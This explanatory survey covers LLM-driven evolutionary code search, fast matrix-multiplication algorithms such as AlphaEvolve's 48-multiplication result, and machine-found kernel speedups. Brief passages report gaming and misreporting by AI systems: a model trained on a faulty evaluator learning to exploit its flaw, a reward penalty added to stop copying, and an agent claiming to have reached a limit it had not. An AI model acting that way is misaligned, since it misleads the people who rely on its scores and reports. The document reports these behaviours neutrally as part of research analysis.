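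Novikov and colleagues say only that AlphaEvolve's database draws on both MAP-Elites and islands. The clearest detailed account is Wang and colleagues' description of OpenEvolve, which may differ from AlphaEvolve. In OpenEvolve, each island has its own grid, and a new candidate competes for a cell in its parent's island. Programs arriving from other islands compete in the same way. A separate archive holds the top programs from all the islands, and the system draws on it more often when refining what already works.

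OpenEvolve also limits the number of programs in its database, to 70 in the setup Wang and colleagues describe. When the database is full, it deletes the lowest-scoring programs but always keeps the newest one. These deletions partly defeat the purpose of the grid, because a weak program that is alone in its cell may be the start of a better approach. Wang and colleagues raised the limit to 10,000. In their tests with a small model, the search progressed faster with the small database over roughly the first 20,000 candidates, but did better with the large one after that. Replacing the grid and islands with a plain ranking by score gave worse results.

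### What the open systems changed

The open-source systems share this basic loop but differ in how they choose the next parent and what they do around that choice.

| System | Choice of parent | Other main features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | from one island, with more weight on top programs | close to AlphaEvolve's published design |
| ShinkaEvolve | by score and number of offspring | filter for near-duplicates, learned choice of model |
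| GEPA | among candidates that are best on at least one case | written lessons from each run |
| CodeEvolve | by rank when refining, at random when exploring | evolving prompts, ancestors in the prompt |
| EvoX | by a rule that a language model rewrites during the run | record of which rules worked, and when |

When refining, CodeEvolve selects each program with probability proportional to 1 divided by its rank. With four programs, the chances are 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%, from best to worst. It raises the share of exploratory attempts when the best score stops improving, and lowers it again when progress resumes.

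One of ShinkaEvolve's selection rules also depends on how many offspring a program already has. Each program's weight is the product of two factors. The first is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the program's score and equals 0.5 for the median program. The second is 1/(1 + N), where N is the program's number of offspring. A top program with four offspring has a weight of at most 0.2, while a median program with none has a weight of 0.5, so the search is at least 2.5 times as likely to pick the median program.

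Before running the evaluator, ShinkaEvolve also checks whether a new program is too similar to existing ones. It turns the code into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and compares this with the embeddings of other programs on the island. If the highest similarity is above 0.95, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful. The check is most useful when evaluation takes much more compute than the check itself.

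GEPA compares candidates by their scores on individual test cases rather than only by their average. Suppose candidate A scores 9, 9 and 2 on three cases, and candidate B scores 3, 3 and 8. A has the better average, but B does better on the third case. GEPA keeps both and picks each as a parent with a probability proportional to the number of cases on which it is best, so it picks B a third of the time. The method needs an evaluator that reports separate scores for a varied set of cases. It helps little on problems that produce a single score, such as circle packing.

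EvoX changes the rules themselves. A strategy in EvoX determines the parent, the examples and the kind of edit to request: a small refinement, a redesign or a free choice. The system uses one strategy for a window of W candidates and measures the rise Δ in the best score. If Δ is below a threshold, a language model writes a new strategy, based on earlier strategies, their results and a summary of the current programs. The programs stay in the database when the strategy changes. EvoX rates each strategy by

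J = Δ × log(1 + s) / √W,

where s is the best score at the start of the window. The logarithm gives more credit for gains from a high starting score, which are usually harder to make. It also makes the rating depend on the scale of the scores. A strategy that starts from a score of zero gets no credit for any gain, because log 1 is zero.

Liu and colleagues report that EvoX did better than the other open systems on most of nearly 200 tasks, but this result doesn't show how much any of these components contributes.

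### Training the model during the search

All the systems above leave the language model unchanged and store what the search finds in the database and the prompts. Some newer systems also train the model on the problem during the search, using the evaluator's score as the reward.

ThetaEvolve adds this training to a simplified version of OpenEvolve. At each step, it draws 32 parents from the database and asks a single small model for 16 edits to each, which gives 512 candidates. Candidates get a negative reward if they crash, break the rules, change nothing or copy any program in the database. Without the penalty for copying, the model could earn high rewards by memorising the best stored program.

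With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, three runs on circle packing averaged 2.35 after 200 steps of training, while three runs without training averaged 2.10 after 600 steps. With a model of 8 billion parameters, the trained and untrained versions both came close to the best known value and differed only in the fifth decimal place. These comparisons count candidates but not the extra computing that training requires. Training on circle packing also improved the small model's results on other problems, which suggests it had learned something general about improving programs. Training didn't replace the database, however. When Wang and colleagues trained the model but made it start from the seed every time, it did worse than an untrained model with the database.

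Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, changed the goal of the training as well. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but a search needs only one excellent result. Their method, TTT-Discover, instead maximises

log E[e^(βR)],

where R is the reward, E is the average over the model's attempts and β controls how much the best attempts count. Suppose one version of the model always scores 5, and another scores 10 on one attempt in ten and 0 on the rest. The averages are 5 and 1, so ordinary training prefers the first. With β = 1, the formula gives 5 for the first and about 7.7 for the second. A large β early in training makes it unstable, so the system adjusts β as it goes.

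TTT-Discover applies the same principle to its choice of starting programs. It gives each stored program s the value

Q(s) + c × P(s) × √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s)),

and prefers programs with high values. Q(s) is the best score that any attempt starting from s has reached, or the program's own score if there have been no attempts. P(s) is higher for programs that rank higher, n(s) counts the attempts from s and its descendants, T counts all attempts, and c sets the weight of the second term. That term shrinks as the search uses a program more, so others get a turn.

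A typical run has 50 training steps with 512 attempts each. It costs about $500, or 2 cents per attempt, excluding the cost of evaluating the 25,600 candidates. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, and set new records on most of the problems they tried. Training also makes a faulty evaluator more harmful, because rewards for exploiting a flaw teach the model to exploit it more often.

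These methods require the ability to update a model's weights, and training a very large model is expensive. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) uses a small model that proposes high-level changes and learns from the scores, and a larger, fixed model that writes the complete programs.

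## Multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications

The standard way to multiply two matrices takes a row of the first and a column of the second, multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. For 2×2 matrices A and B, the top-right entry of the product C is

c12 = a11·b12 + a12·b22.

Each of the four entries of C takes two multiplications, so the total is eight. For n×n matrices it is n³. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do the 2×2 case with seven:

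```
m1 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22)      c11 = m1 + m4 - m5 + m7
m2 = (a21 + a22) b11             c12 = m3 + m5
m3 = a11 (b12 - b22)             c21 = m2 + m4
m4 = a22 (b21 - b11)             c22 = m1 - m2 + m3 + m6
m5 = (a11 + a12) b22
m6 = (a21 - a11)(b11 + b12)
m7 = (a12 - a22)(b21 + b22)
```

For instance, adding m3 and m5 gives a11·b12 − a11·b22 + a11·b22 + a12·b22. The two middle terms cancel, which leaves c12.

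Strassen's formulas need 18 additions and subtractions where the standard method needs four, so they are not worth using on single numbers. They become useful when the entries are themselves matrices. A program can split two 4×4 matrices into 2×2 blocks, apply the formulas to the blocks, and then use them again to compute each of the seven block products. Each product takes seven multiplications, for a total of 49 instead of 64. For n×n matrices with n = 2^k, applying the formulas at k levels takes 7^k = n^(log₂ 7) multiplications, or about n^2.807.

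This works only because every product in the formulas keeps its combination of A's entries on the left and its combination of B's entries on the right. The order matters because XY and YX are usually different when X and Y are matrices.

### An algorithm as a sum of simple tables

The search for such formulas is easier to automate when matrix multiplication is written as a tensor, the same kind of three-dimensional table that AlphaTensor used as its game board. For 2×2 matrices the table is 4×4×4, with one dimension for the entries of A, one for those of B and one for those of C. A position holds 1 if the product of its entries from A and B is a term in its entry of C, and 0 otherwise. Eight of the 64 positions hold 1.

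Each multiplication in Strassen's method also corresponds to a table, but a much simpler one that three short lists describe completely. Take m5, with the entries in the order 11, 12, 21, 22:

- u = (1, 1, 0, 0), because the left factor is a11 + a12
- v = (0, 0, 0, 1), because the right factor is b22
- w = (−1, 1, 0, 0), because m5 enters c11 with a minus sign and c12 with a plus sign

Each number in the table is the product of the matching numbers from the three lists, so four positions are non-zero. Only the one that puts a12·b22 into c12 is needed, so the other six multiplications have to cancel the remaining three.

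An algorithm of this kind with R multiplications is therefore a list of R simple tables that add up to the tensor T:

T(x, y, z) = u₁(x)v₁(y)w₁(z) + … + u_R(x)v_R(y)w_R(z) for every position (x, y, z).

The rank of the tensor is the smallest R for which such a sum exists. For 2×2 matrices the rank is seven, so no algorithm can use fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

### Easy to check and hard to find

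For 4×4 matrices, each direction of the table has 16 entries, so the table has 16³ = 4,096 positions, each with one equation. To check a proposed algorithm with 48 multiplications, a program computes 48 products of three numbers at every position and compares their sum with the required 0 or 1. This takes about 400,000 multiplications, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. If the program uses exact fractions, there is no rounding error, so passing the check proves that the algorithm is correct for every pair of 4×4 matrices.

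Finding the algorithm means solving the same 4,096 equations for the coefficients. Each of the 48 multiplications has three lists of 16 coefficients, so there are 2,304 unknowns. Even if every coefficient had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would be around 10¹⁰⁹⁹ combinations. Every equation contains products of three unknowns, so the standard methods for linear equations don't apply. A numerical search can bring the total error close to zero without ever reaching values that solve the equations exactly.

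The problem is hard even for 3×3 matrices, where the best known algorithm has used 23 multiplications since 1976. Perminov (2026), in *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices*, reports that the minimum for ordinary numbers is between 21 and 23, and that the lower bound of 21 dates only from October 2026. His searches found 62,029 algorithms with 23 multiplications, all distinct up to the symmetries of the tensor, but none with 22.

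### AlphaEvolve's search

Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to evolve the numerical routine that searches for the coefficients, rather than the coefficients themselves. The seed routine fills the lists with random complex numbers, then reduces the difference between the sum of the tables and the tensor.

For each matrix size, the score combined the lowest number of multiplications found with the share of random starts that reached it. Including the share gave candidates partial credit for progress toward a lower count. A candidate that finds 49 multiplications from half of its starts is probably closer to finding 48 than one that finds 49 from one start in twenty.

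Because the evaluator rounded every coefficient before the check, the language model was prompted to write programs that favour values close to integers or half-integers. In the 15 edits that led to the final program, the model added a penalty for coefficients far from such values. The penalty starts at zero and grows during the run, so the program can first look for a rough solution and then push it towards exact values. Other edits made the starting values smaller, penalised very large coefficients and added random noise that fades during the run. These are common techniques in numerical optimisation, but it was difficult to find a combination that works on this problem. The evaluator could directly measure how well each combination worked.

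The evolved programs improved the best known count for 14 sizes. This table gives some of the results, including two sizes where AlphaEvolve only matched the record:

| Matrices | Previous best | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 times 3×3 | 23 | 23 |
| 3×4 times 4×7 | 66 | 63 |
| 4×4 times 4×4 | 49 | 48 |
| 4×4 times 4×8 | 98 | 96 |
| 4×5 times 5×6 | 93 | 90 |
| 5×5 times 5×5 | 93 | 93 |

Most of these results, including the algorithm with 48 multiplications, came from the simple seed. For some sizes, the researchers got better results by adding their own ideas to the seed, so not all of the improvement came from the search.

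### How new the 48 was

The 4×4 result drew the most attention because Strassen's record of 49 multiplications had stood for 56 years. Several other algorithms already used fewer than 49, but each differs from AlphaEvolve's in an important way.

Some of them swap the two sides of a product. One old trick computes a sum of two products as

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂.

A program can compute a₁a₂ once for each row of A and b₁b₂ once for each column of B, then reuse the results. For 4×4 matrices, this takes 32 + 8 + 8 = 48 multiplications. But the formula assumes that b₂a₂ equals a₂b₂, which fails when the entries are blocks. The method therefore can't be applied recursively to larger matrices, so its savings don't build up as Strassen's do.

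AlphaTensor's 2022 record of 47 multiplications for 4×4 matrices holds only in two-element arithmetic, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Plus and minus are the same there, so terms cancel more easily. Any algorithm with whole-number coefficients also works in two-element arithmetic, since one can replace each coefficient with its remainder on division by 2. The reverse conversion is harder. It uses a procedure called lifting, which tries to extend a solution to remainders on division by 4, then 8 and so on, until it can recover ordinary numbers. *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (Perminov, 2026) lists the 47-multiplication algorithm among those that cannot be lifted.

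The closest precedent is an algorithm that Igor Kaporin published in November 2024, six months before AlphaEvolve's. It also multiplies 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, and it can be applied recursively. Novikov and colleagues are therefore wrong to call AlphaEvolve the first method to find such an algorithm. The two algorithms are different, though, as later work on their coefficients showed.

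Both started out with complex coefficients. A complex multiplication takes three or four ordinary ones, so neither algorithm was any use for speeding up the multiplication of real matrices, which are what most programs work with. The way round this relies on a symmetry. If P, Q and R are invertible matrices, then

(PAQ⁻¹)(QBR⁻¹) = P(AB)R⁻¹.

One can therefore transform A and B, apply a known algorithm and transform the result back. Combining the transformations with the algorithm's coefficients gives a new algorithm with the same number of multiplications. A suitable choice of P, Q and R may make all the coefficients real.

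In June 2025, a month after AlphaEvolve's launch, the French mathematicians Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic rewrote its algorithm so that it uses only fractions and works in any arithmetic where one can divide by 2. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (current version 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve's 48 terms form two families, one of 16 and one of 32, and that a small group of symmetries generates each family from a single term. The mathematicians therefore only had to make two terms and four symmetries rational to make all 48 terms rational.

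Their search involved some educated guesses. In *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026) replaced the guesses with a systematic method that either finds a rational version of a complex algorithm or proves that none exists. They proved that Kaporin's algorithm has no real version, so no choice of P, Q and R can turn it into AlphaEvolve's. They also proved that AlphaEvolve's algorithm has no version with whole-number coefficients. Because it needs fractions, its 48-multiplication count doesn't carry over to two-element arithmetic, where 2 equals 0 and dividing by 2 is impossible.

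This follow-up work was much easier because outsiders could check the 48-multiplication algorithm exactly from the published coefficients, without access to AlphaEvolve, and start improving it at once.

### From multiplications to running time

An algorithm that multiplies 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications can be applied recursively to n×n matrices, which takes about n^2.792 multiplications, since log₄ 48 ≈ 2.792. Strassen's exponent is 2.807. The evaluator checks correctness exactly, but it counts only multiplications, which is a rather weak proxy for speed.

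*A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) gives a version of the 48-multiplication method and lists all its steps. Besides the 48 multiplications, it needs 256 additions and subtractions and 28 multiplications or divisions by a power of two. The table compares it with the standard method and Strassen's original formulas, counting all operations equally and applying each fast method recursively until the blocks are single numbers.

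| Method | 4×4: multiplications | 4×4: all operations | 1,024 rows: multiplications | 1,024 rows: all operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64 | 112 | 1.07 billion | 2.15 billion |
| Strassen | 49 | 247 | 282 million | 1.97 billion |
| 48 multiplications | 48 | 332 | 255 million | 2.51 billion |

For matrices with 1,024 rows, the new algorithm uses about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's but 27% more operations in total. It also uses more operations than the standard method.

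A sensible program would stop the recursion early. It could cut each matrix into a 4×4 grid of blocks with 256 rows, use the new algorithm once, and multiply the blocks in the standard way. This takes 1.63 billion operations, compared with 1.65 billion for two rounds of Strassen, a saving of 1.7%. Each use of the algorithm in place of two rounds of Strassen can save at most one part in 49, or about 2%.

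This small gain can easily disappear on real hardware. Adding two blocks takes one operation for every three numbers moved to or from memory, while multiplying two blocks with 256 rows uses each number 256 times. The extra additions therefore take up a larger share of the time than of the operation count. Accelerator chips also have circuits built for standard matrix products, so the multiplications that a fast algorithm avoids would have taken unusually little time. Storing the intermediate sums takes extra memory, and matrices whose sizes don't divide evenly need padding.

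Moran and colleagues write that fast algorithms are often slower than the standard one in practice. Medley, Gokul and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F₂*, point out that some beat it at practical sizes. Both can be true, because speed depends on the chip, the matrix size and the quality of the code. The 48-multiplication algorithm has an exact proof of correctness, but none of these papers includes a timing comparison with a well-tuned standard routine on an accelerator. AlphaEvolve contributed to training Gemini through a different kind of search, for kernels that do the same arithmetic faster.

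### Rounding errors

An algorithm that is exact on paper can lose accuracy on a computer, which keeps only a limited number of digits. Suppose a11 = 1, a12 = 0, b12 = 1 and b22 = 100,000,000. The standard method gives c12 = 1 × 1 + 0 × 100,000,000 = 1, which is correct. Strassen's method first computes b12 − b22 = −99,999,999. In the common 32-bit format this rounds to −100,000,000, so m3 = −100,000,000 and m5 = 100,000,000. Adding them gives c12 = 0 instead of 1.

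The exact check can't detect this because it tests the formulas in arithmetic without rounding. Algorithms with the same number of multiplications can differ a lot in accuracy, and one can search for more accurate ones by varying P, Q and R. Dumas and colleagues found their more accurate version of the 48-multiplication algorithm this way. They bound the largest error by a factor that grows with the size n of the matrices. When the input matrices are measured by the square root of the sum of their squared entries, the factor grows like n^2.772 for Strassen's algorithm, n^2.628 for the first rational version of the 48-multiplication algorithm and n^2.335 for the new version.

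With the inputs measured by their largest entry instead, Strassen's bound is still slightly better, at n^3.585 against n^3.605. These are worst-case bounds, so the team also ran the algorithms on random matrices, where the new version almost always had the smallest error of the fast methods they compared. They reduced the error by working on the coefficients after the search had ended. AlphaEvolve accepts several scores, so a search could also include accuracy as a second score from the start.

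### Records since AlphaEvolve

Other researchers have continued to lower the counts, mostly without language models. Their main tool is the flip graph, a way of moving from one correct algorithm to another. Suppose two multiplications share the same left factor p. The first computes p·q and adds it to some entries of C according to a list w. The second computes p·q′ and adds it according to w′. The search can replace them with p·(q + q′), added according to w, and p·q′, added according to w′ − w. The result is the same, so the new algorithm is also correct.

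A search makes such flips at random. Two multiplications may eventually share both factors, and the search can then merge them into one. If it gets stuck, it can split a multiplication in two and continue. Every algorithm along the way is correct by construction, so the search spends no time on incorrect ones.

The steps also take very little compute. Medley and colleagues make more than a billion of them per second on a single GPU, and in September 2026 they lowered the record for multiplying 7×7 matrices in two-element arithmetic from 248 multiplications to 245. AlphaEvolve, by comparison, calls a language model for every candidate program, although each program can then try many solutions on its own. Flip graphs are so fast because they build in what mathematicians know about this tensor. Like AlphaTensor, they can't be used to find a scheduling rule.

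Perminov covered 680 sizes, up to 16×16 matrices, with a laptop and a desktop computer. By June 2026 he had lowered the best known multiplication count for 207 of them. About a tenth of these improvements came directly from the flip graph. Most came from combining algorithms for small matrices into algorithms for larger ones, which saves multiplications wherever several multiplications in the first algorithm share a factor. The 9×9 record, for example, fell from 498 multiplications to 486.

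The best counts for square matrices in papers from 2026 are:

| Size | Standard method | Best known | Exponent if applied recursively |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 8 | 7 | 2.807 |
| 3×3 | 27 | 23 | 2.854 |
| 4×4 | 64 | 48 | 2.792 |
| 5×5 | 125 | 93 | 2.816 |
| 9×9 | 729 | 486 | 2.815 |

These counts are for ordinary numbers. A 3×3 algorithm would have to use at most 21 multiplications to beat Strassen's exponent. Finding one with 22 would settle part of an old question, but it would not reduce the work of multiplying large matrices. Of the sizes in the table, only 4×4 has an algorithm that beats Strassen's exponent.

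Methods for some rectangular sizes also have exponents below Strassen's. A method that multiplies an m×n matrix by an n×p matrix with R multiplications has an exponent of 3 log R / log(mnp). Perminov's earlier paper, *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (2026), gives a method for multiplying 4×4 by 4×10 matrices with 115 multiplications, for an exponent of about 2.805. By June he had counted 52 sizes with exponents below Strassen's. The methods for five of the 23 newest sizes use only the coefficients −1, 0 and 1, which makes them easier to implement because the program never has to multiply by a constant.

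Theorists have pushed the exponent much lower, to 2.371339, but their methods are faster only for matrices far too large for real computers to handle. The small algorithms could be practical on existing machines.

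## Speeding up the kernels that train and run models

Doing fewer multiplications can speed up a matrix product. A kernel can also do the same multiplications in less time by moving less data or leaving less of the chip idle. Most searches on kernels for training and running models have been for savings of this second kind.

### Arithmetic and data movement

An accelerator chip holds most of its data in a large main memory, but it has to copy the data into a much smaller on-chip memory before doing arithmetic on it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) lists the limits of one chip, Google's TPU v5e. The chip can do 197 trillion operations per second on matrices of 16-bit numbers, and its main memory can transfer 820 billion bytes per second, so it can do about 240 operations in the time it takes to transfer one byte.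 A kernel that does fewer operations than that per byte is memory-bound, which means it has to wait for data. A kernel that does more is compute-bound, which means that arithmetic sets its speed.

Adding two lists of 16-bit numbers takes one operation for every six bytes moved, because each addition reads two numbers from memory and writes one back. Even the best kernel for this task will use less than 0.1% of the chip's peak speed.

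Matrix multiplication can do much better because it uses each number in many products. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, or 0.70 milliseconds at peak speed. But if the kernel fetched a row and a column from main memory for every entry of the result, it would move 275 gigabytes, which would take 335 milliseconds.

Tiling avoids most of this traffic. The kernel divides the result into blocks, called tiles, and finishes one tile at a time. With t-by-t tiles, the kernel uses each number it fetches in t multiplications instead of one, so it reads 1/t as much data.

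| Rows and columns per tile | Data moved | Time to move it | Time for the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no tiling) | 275 GB | 335 ms | 0.70 ms |
| 128 | 2.2 GB | 2.7 ms | 0.70 ms |
| 512 | 0.57 GB | 0.70 ms | 0.70 ms |
| 1,024 | 0.30 GB | 0.37 ms | 0.70 ms |

The chip can fetch data for the next step while it works on the current one, so the whole product takes at least as long as the fetching or the computing, whichever is longer. In this example, tiles larger than 512 save no more time.

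However, larger tiles take up more on-chip memory, which other operations may also need, and can waste work on matrices that don't divide evenly into tiles. A matrix with 1,100 rows needs two tiles of 1,024 rows, so 46% of the rows processed are padding. With 128-row tiles, it needs nine, and padding falls to about 5%. The best tile size also depends on which shapes the chip's matrix unit handles well and on details of the compiler, so it is hard to work out by hand.

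### The tiling rule for Gemini

Kernel engineers usually choose tile sizes in one of two ways. An autotuner times many sizes for a particular matrix shape and keeps the fastest, but it has to run again whenever the shape changes. A handwritten rule immediately gives a tile size for any shape, but can take months to develop.

Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to evolve such a rule for an important matrix-multiplication kernel in Gemini's training, without changing the kernel's arithmetic. The evaluator timed the kernel on real TPUs with half of the collected shapes, and they held out the other half for testing.

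The evolved rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. The search took days, while earlier rules had taken several months of engineering, and Google put the result into production. Novikov and colleagues don't say how many shapes they used, how much the speedup varied between shapes or how the rule performed on the held-out half alone. They call the 1% a "corresponding" reduction, without saying whether they measured it on full training runs or calculated it from the kernel's share of training time.

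### From one kernel to a whole training run

The kernel originally took about 5% of the training time. If it now runs 1.23 times as fast, it takes 1 − 1/1.23, or 18.7%, less time, so its share must have been about 5.3% for the whole run to take 1% less time. If Novikov and colleagues instead mean that the kernel's running time fell by 23%, its share was about 4.3%.

This estimate assumes that nothing else runs at the same time as the kernel. If part of the kernel's work overlapped with communication between chips, for example, some of its speedup would not have reduced the total running time, so its share of that time would have to be larger than estimated.

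The share also limits how much further work on the kernel can shorten training. Even if the kernel took no time, training would be only 5.3% shorter than before the search. The table shows how training time would change if each new round of search made the kernel another 1.23 times as fast, with the original time set to 100.

| Rounds | Time in the kernel | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 100 |
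| 1 | 4.3 | 99.0 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 98.2 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 97.5 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 96.6 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 95.3 |

In practice, further rounds would soon save even less, because the kernel would reach the chip's limits. A compute-bound kernel that already runs at 60% of peak speed can become at most 1.67 times as fast by using the chip better, but three successive 1.23-fold speedups would require a factor of 1.86.

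Gains in different parts of the training run combine into a larger saving. Ten successive improvements that each cut total training time by 1% would reduce it by almost 10%, but halving it would take 69 of them. Speeding up every part of the run by a factor of 1.23 would cut the total time by 19%.

Gemini also writes AlphaEvolve's edits, so faster training could in principle lead to further improvements. Suppose that each 1% saved leads to another r%, through extra experiments or better models, and that this repeats. The total saving is then

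1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r) percent, if r is less than 1.

With r = 0.1, the original 1% becomes 1.11%, and with r = 0.5 it becomes 2%. The process would keep accelerating only if r stayed at 1 or more. None of the work on kernels measures r, but it is probably small for this improvement alone, because a 1% cut in training time is worth about as much as 1% more chips.

The engineering time saved may matter more than the 1%. New chips and new models need new kernels, and a rule that suits one chip may work poorly on the next. If a search takes days, engineers can repeat it for each new chip or model.

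### Attention kernels

Attention is the central operation of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. For each token, it scores the other tokens, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average information from those tokens. For a text of 32,768 tokens, the table of scores has more than a billion entries. At two bytes per score, the table takes up 2.1 gigabytes for each attention head, and a model has many heads working in parallel.

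The standard kernel, FlashAttention, processes the table in tiles and never stores all of it. The final weights depend on every score, so the kernel keeps a running total and a running maximum. When a tile contains a higher score than any before, the kernel scales down the result so far. For example, if the maximum rises from 3 to 5, it multiplies the result by e^(3−5), or about 0.14.

Novikov and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to a FlashAttention kernel for running a heavily used transformer on GPUs. The search edited intermediate code that a compiler had already optimised, making the kernel 32% faster and the steps that prepare its inputs and process its outputs 15% faster. Candidates had to pass tests on random inputs before human experts confirmed the final version. Novikov and colleagues don't report an end-to-end speedup. If the kernel took 20% of the model's running time, a 32% speedup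 would cut the total by just under 5%.

*AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which the chip maker NVIDIA published in March, has a coding agent handle the whole step of producing a new version. In AlphaEvolve, a fixed procedure picks the parent and the language model then proposes an edit. AVO's agent reads earlier versions and hardware manuals, edits the kernel, runs the evaluator, studies where the time goes and tries again. It saves a new version only if the output is correct and it runs at least as fast as the best so far. When the agent gets stuck, a supervising process reviews the whole run and suggests new directions.

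The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, worked for seven days on attention for NVIDIA's B200 GPU. It tried more than 500 directions and saved 40 versions. Chen and colleagues compared the result with cuDNN, NVIDIA's closed-source library, and with FlashAttention-4, the latest open version. Experts had spent months tuning each for this generation of chips. On causal attention, where each token uses only itself and earlier tokens, the new kernel was 0.4% to 3.5% faster than cuDNN and 5.0% to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4. Without that restriction, it was about 2% faster than cuDNN on long texts, and any difference on shorter ones was within measurement noise.

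The largest of the analysed improvements came from doing more arithmetic. Version 19 checked whether each rescaling was necessary and skipped it if not, but the check made groups of threads wait for one another. Version 20 always computes the scaling factor and uses 1 when nothing has changed. This removed the waiting and raised throughput by 8.1% on non-causal attention. It also allowed a way of keeping memory operations in order with less overhead. Such side effects make these kernels hard to tune one setting at a time.

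Chen and colleagues also tested the kernel on 80 combinations of batch size, text length and masking, nearly all of them new to the search. It was 10% faster than cuDNN on average and 3% faster than FlashAttention-4, so its speedup was not limited to the search's test cases, but it was slower than cuDNN on 12 of the 80. The kernel covers only the forward pass, and training also needs a backward pass. A 3.5% speedup in a kernel that takes 20% of a job's running time saves about 0.7% of the total time.

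On three other attention tasks, AVO's kernels were on average about 31% faster than those from the best of three earlier search systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. Every system ran for about 11 hours per task on the same type of GPU. Chen and colleagues don't say which language models the earlier systems used, so the agent's freedom may not explain the whole difference. On one of these tasks, AVO beat the expert reference in only 10.5% of the workloads.

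In 24-hour runs on one kernel, the full system reached 18.4 microseconds, compared with 34.6 without the supervising process and 18.8 without the manuals and reference code. At least on this task, the agent seems to have needed the supervisor's redirection more than the information in those materials.

### How the baseline changes the result

Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Ask, Don't Equip* with KernelSeek, a system that gives a coding agent an evaluator and ordinary programming tools. When the agent stalls or claims to have reached a limit, a person asks it short questions, such as which test cases are bringing down the average.

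KernelSeek wrote attention kernels for two NVIDIA GPUs, the H200 and the newer B200. The team tested them on 182 scenarios for each chip, although the B200 kernel doesn't yet support 28 of them. They compared the kernels with FlashAttention and with the fastest alternative they could find for each scenario. The alternatives included cuDNN. The table gives average speedups, so 1.10 means 10% faster.

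| Chip | Compared with | All comparable scenarios | Production shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | FlashAttention-3 | 1.16 | 1.10 |
| H200 | fastest available kernel | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| B200 | FlashAttention-4 | 1.46 | 1.10 |
| B200 | fastest available kernel | 1.07 | 1.02 |

On the B200, the advantage falls from 46% to 7% when the baseline includes cuDNN, and to 2% on the shapes that matter most in practice. The 7% is an average over 124 scenarios, and another kernel was faster in 61 of them. Many of the largest gains came from very short kernels, where much of the measured time is spent launching FlashAttention rather than doing its arithmetic. The fastest-alternative baseline is demanding, because a user would have to switch between libraries to match it. But comparing a new kernel with the best one already available gives a better estimate of how much computing it will save.

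KernelSeek relied on human input, and its main sessions include 162 human messages and about 11,500 tool calls by the agent. Before building it, the team tried an autonomous agent similar to AVO, with distilled profiler reports, documentation and a store of lessons. That agent reached half the speed of FlashAttention-3 and then stopped improving, while KernelSeek reached 1.13 times FlashAttention-3's speed on the same 26 test configurations. Each system had only one run, and KernelSeek had already spent two days on a related set of tests, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the questions.

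Oliaro and colleagues also put the agent inside an evolutionary search, and the result shows why a search should time more than the kernel. The search raised a B200 kernel from 0.29 to 0.78 times the speed of FlashAttention-4 and then stalled, although by then the kernel itself took fewer clock cycles than FlashAttention-4. After a person asked where the time was going, the agent timed the whole call and found that the program was waiting for data copies outside the kernel, a delay that further edits to the kernel could not have removed.

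### Code that experts have tuned less

Gorantala and colleagues had the same problem with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it. The method is so slow that better kernels could make a large difference. When they used AlphaEvolve to optimise only polynomial multiplication, the full operation became no faster. They then let it change several kernels together and scored each candidate by how long the full operation took.

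The searches ran on 100 TPU v5e chips and found these improvements within 24 hours. The baselines were specialised TPU libraries written by human experts. A central step called bootstrapping fell from 10 to 4 milliseconds, a speedup of 2.5 times. Two operations in another encryption scheme became 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast. The largest single gain in bootstrapping came from removing a conversion to 8-bit integers. The values only ranged from 0 to 255, and the 16-bit format already in use can represent them exactly.

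The evaluator encrypted random inputs, ran the candidate and compared the decrypted output with the right answer. An early version didn't test every entry of a small lookup table and could have accepted a false speedup, so the team added the missing cases. A programmer still reviews the best candidate before it goes into the library.

A factor of 2.5 is far more than AVO gained on attention, probably because fewer engineers have worked on encryption for TPUs. AVO likewise gained more on GatedDeltaNet, a newer alternative to standard attention, where its kernel was up to 4.1 times as fast as an open-source library's.

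Meta has many kernels that experts have had little time to tune. Its advertising system uses more than 1,500 models on chips from NVIDIA and AMD and on Meta's own MTIA chips, and each type of chip needs its own version of a kernel. *KernelEvolve* (2025), the paper on Meta's kernel-writing system, puts the work at two to eight weeks of an expert's time per version. The system searches a tree of candidates and scores each one by

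time of the compiled PyTorch version / time of the candidate,

or zero if the candidate crashes or gives wrong results. PyTorch is a widely used machine-learning library, and its compiler produces reasonable kernels automatically. The paper reports speedups over PyTorch of between 1.25 and 17 times, depending on the operation. The factor of 17 is for a normalisation step on an MTIA chip, and says as much about the PyTorch version on that chip as about the search.

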